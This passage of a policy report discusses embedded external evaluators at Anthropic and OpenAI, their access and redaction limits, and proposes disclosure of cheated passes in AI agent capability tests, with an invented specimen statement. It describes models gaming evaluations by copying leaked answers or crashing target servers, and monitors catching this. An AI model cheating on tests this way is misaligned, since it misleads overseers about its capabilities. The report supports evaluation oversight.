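The best combination is a public statement with counts and corrected scores for every agent test of a dangerous capability, with the transcripts given confidentially to a regulator. Independent review is more expensive, so it makes most sense where a decision depends on a few runs or a score close to a threshold. The rule should specify the questions publishers must answer and let them choose their methods. New York's new office could try to introduce this rule for developers there, and the AI Office could move in the same direction through guidance. Government institutes, which those rules don't cover, could adopt it as their own policy.

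### What independent review looks like so far

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, naming Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms differ:

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
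|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Many past training and evaluation transcripts, and raw reasoning from a few models | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and flagged behaviour |
| Company's power over the report | Can require redactions in preset categories | Can request redactions of non-public information | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
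| Evaluator's right to explain limits | Can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Can say whether restrictions affected its conclusions | Can explain how redactions affected its conclusions |

Evaluators with this kind of access could read the original transcripts behind a system card's scores instead of relying on new runs. At Anthropic, for example, METR could probably find out how many ExploitGym captures the judge rejected.

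OpenAI says its programme's initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*), so the programme isn't set up to check capability scores. The Transluce project comes closest to doing so. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviours such as reward hacking. METR will also have access to training and evaluation transcripts from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Both organisations could learn a lot about how reliably OpenAI notices cheating, but neither is assigned to correct a cyber or biology score.

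#### Limits on publication

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction matters because companies make some threshold decisions before release, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. If a reviewer under the same restriction found that such a decision relied on passes obtained by cheating, they could tell OpenAI, but not the public at the time. Transluce will at least give its unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. It will also report which access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

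Apollo Research faces a different restriction, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes. It can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee mentioned that a score included copied answers, Apollo would need to find evidence in the transcripts or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits "meta-transparency" and an essential part of the agreement.

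Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but EconoTimes notes that Anthropic decides whether material falls within the categories it can redact. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research, explaining that the information could help other AI developers move faster. An error rate for a cheating monitor or a count of rejected passes would hardly help them do that, so a disclosure statement should lose less to redaction than the research assessment did.

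The arrangement has already allowed METR to disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and other unpublished data.

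#### Doubts about access and independence

Some safety researchers think OpenAI's programme is too restrictive. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow access and can't read the company's internal Slack messages. She says employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

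Von Arx's criticism matters less for checking transcripts than for investigating a company's safety culture. To check transcripts, a reviewer mainly needs the complete runs, the task instructions and the grader's decisions. But employees may know which results their colleagues doubted, which would help the reviewer decide where to start.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, questions METR's fitness as a reviewer, arguing that it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. However, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't pay METR for this work, and that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees.

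Gyges is right that a company can withdraw voluntary access, which is a reason to give a regulator its own right to see transcripts. Social ties are less of a problem when a reviewer only counts cheated passes, as long as the reviewer publishes its definition of a cheated pass and a second reviewer can check the same runs. The shortage of staff is harder to solve, because six people who also have to investigate incidents and company practices can't read the transcripts behind every score. Developers would still have to do most of the checking.

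Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need the same level of access as employees. Governments may eventually help provide this access. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including the evaluators' funding and independence.

### A specimen disclosure

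The following statement is for an invented cyber evaluation with 50 tasks and four runs per task. It answers all five questions in about 120 words.

> A language-model monitor read all 200 transcripts, along with each task's rules and intended solution. Two staff members read the 17 passes it flagged and a random 40 of the other 79. Cheating meant passing with a published or leaked answer, or satisfying the grader without exploiting the target. In a test, the monitor caught 51 of 60 known cheating runs and wrongly flagged six of 100 honest ones. Staff confirmed cheating in 12 of the 17 flagged passes and none of the 40 others. Nine had copied online solutions and three had crashed the server. Counting all 12 as failures lowers the score from 48% (96 of 200) to 42% (84 of 200). Eight failed runs also included attempts to cheat.

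A reader can use these figures to estimate how much cheating was missed. The monitor caught 85% of known cases, so 12 confirmed cases suggest about 14 in total. Two cheated passes may therefore remain in the score, and removing them would lower it to 41%. Finding no cheating in the sample of 40 doesn't rule this out, because a sample that size would miss both passes about a quarter of the time.

The reader can also see that the model might have scored 52% without cheating, if it could have honestly solved the 12 tasks it passed by cheating and the eight on which it tried to cheat and failed. So the publisher couldn't use this evaluation alone to show that the model was below a 50% threshold, and would have to close the shortcuts and run those tasks again.

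The statement contains no attack code, task names or monitor prompts, so a publisher could put it in a system card without telling an attacker anything useful.

### Adjusting the duty to the test and the evaluator

For a multiple-choice test without tools, one sentence is enough: "The model had no tools or internet access, and staff checked that the prompts did not contain the answers." The publisher should explain separately how it dealt with answers in the training data. If the model could search the web or run code, the full disclosure requirement should apply, even if its final answer is a single letter.

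Agent tests need all five answers, and the publisher may have to choose which runs to review based on how it reports the score. If it reports how many tasks the model solved at least once, reviewers should look for at least one success without cheating on each task counted as solved. If several agents work together, reviewers should read all the agents' logs.

Small evaluators should have to answer the same questions but be free to use simpler methods. A university group with 30 passing runs doesn't need a monitor, because one person could read all of them in about 20 hours. The group could then report that one person read every passing run, that nobody measured how often that person misses cheating, and that it excluded two passes. Government institutes could lend labelled transcripts or tested monitors to groups that can't afford to build their own.

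On a small benchmark, each cheated pass has a large effect on the score, whatever the size of the organization running the test. On a 15-task test with one attempt per task, the publisher should read the transcript of every pass, which would take no more than ten hours.
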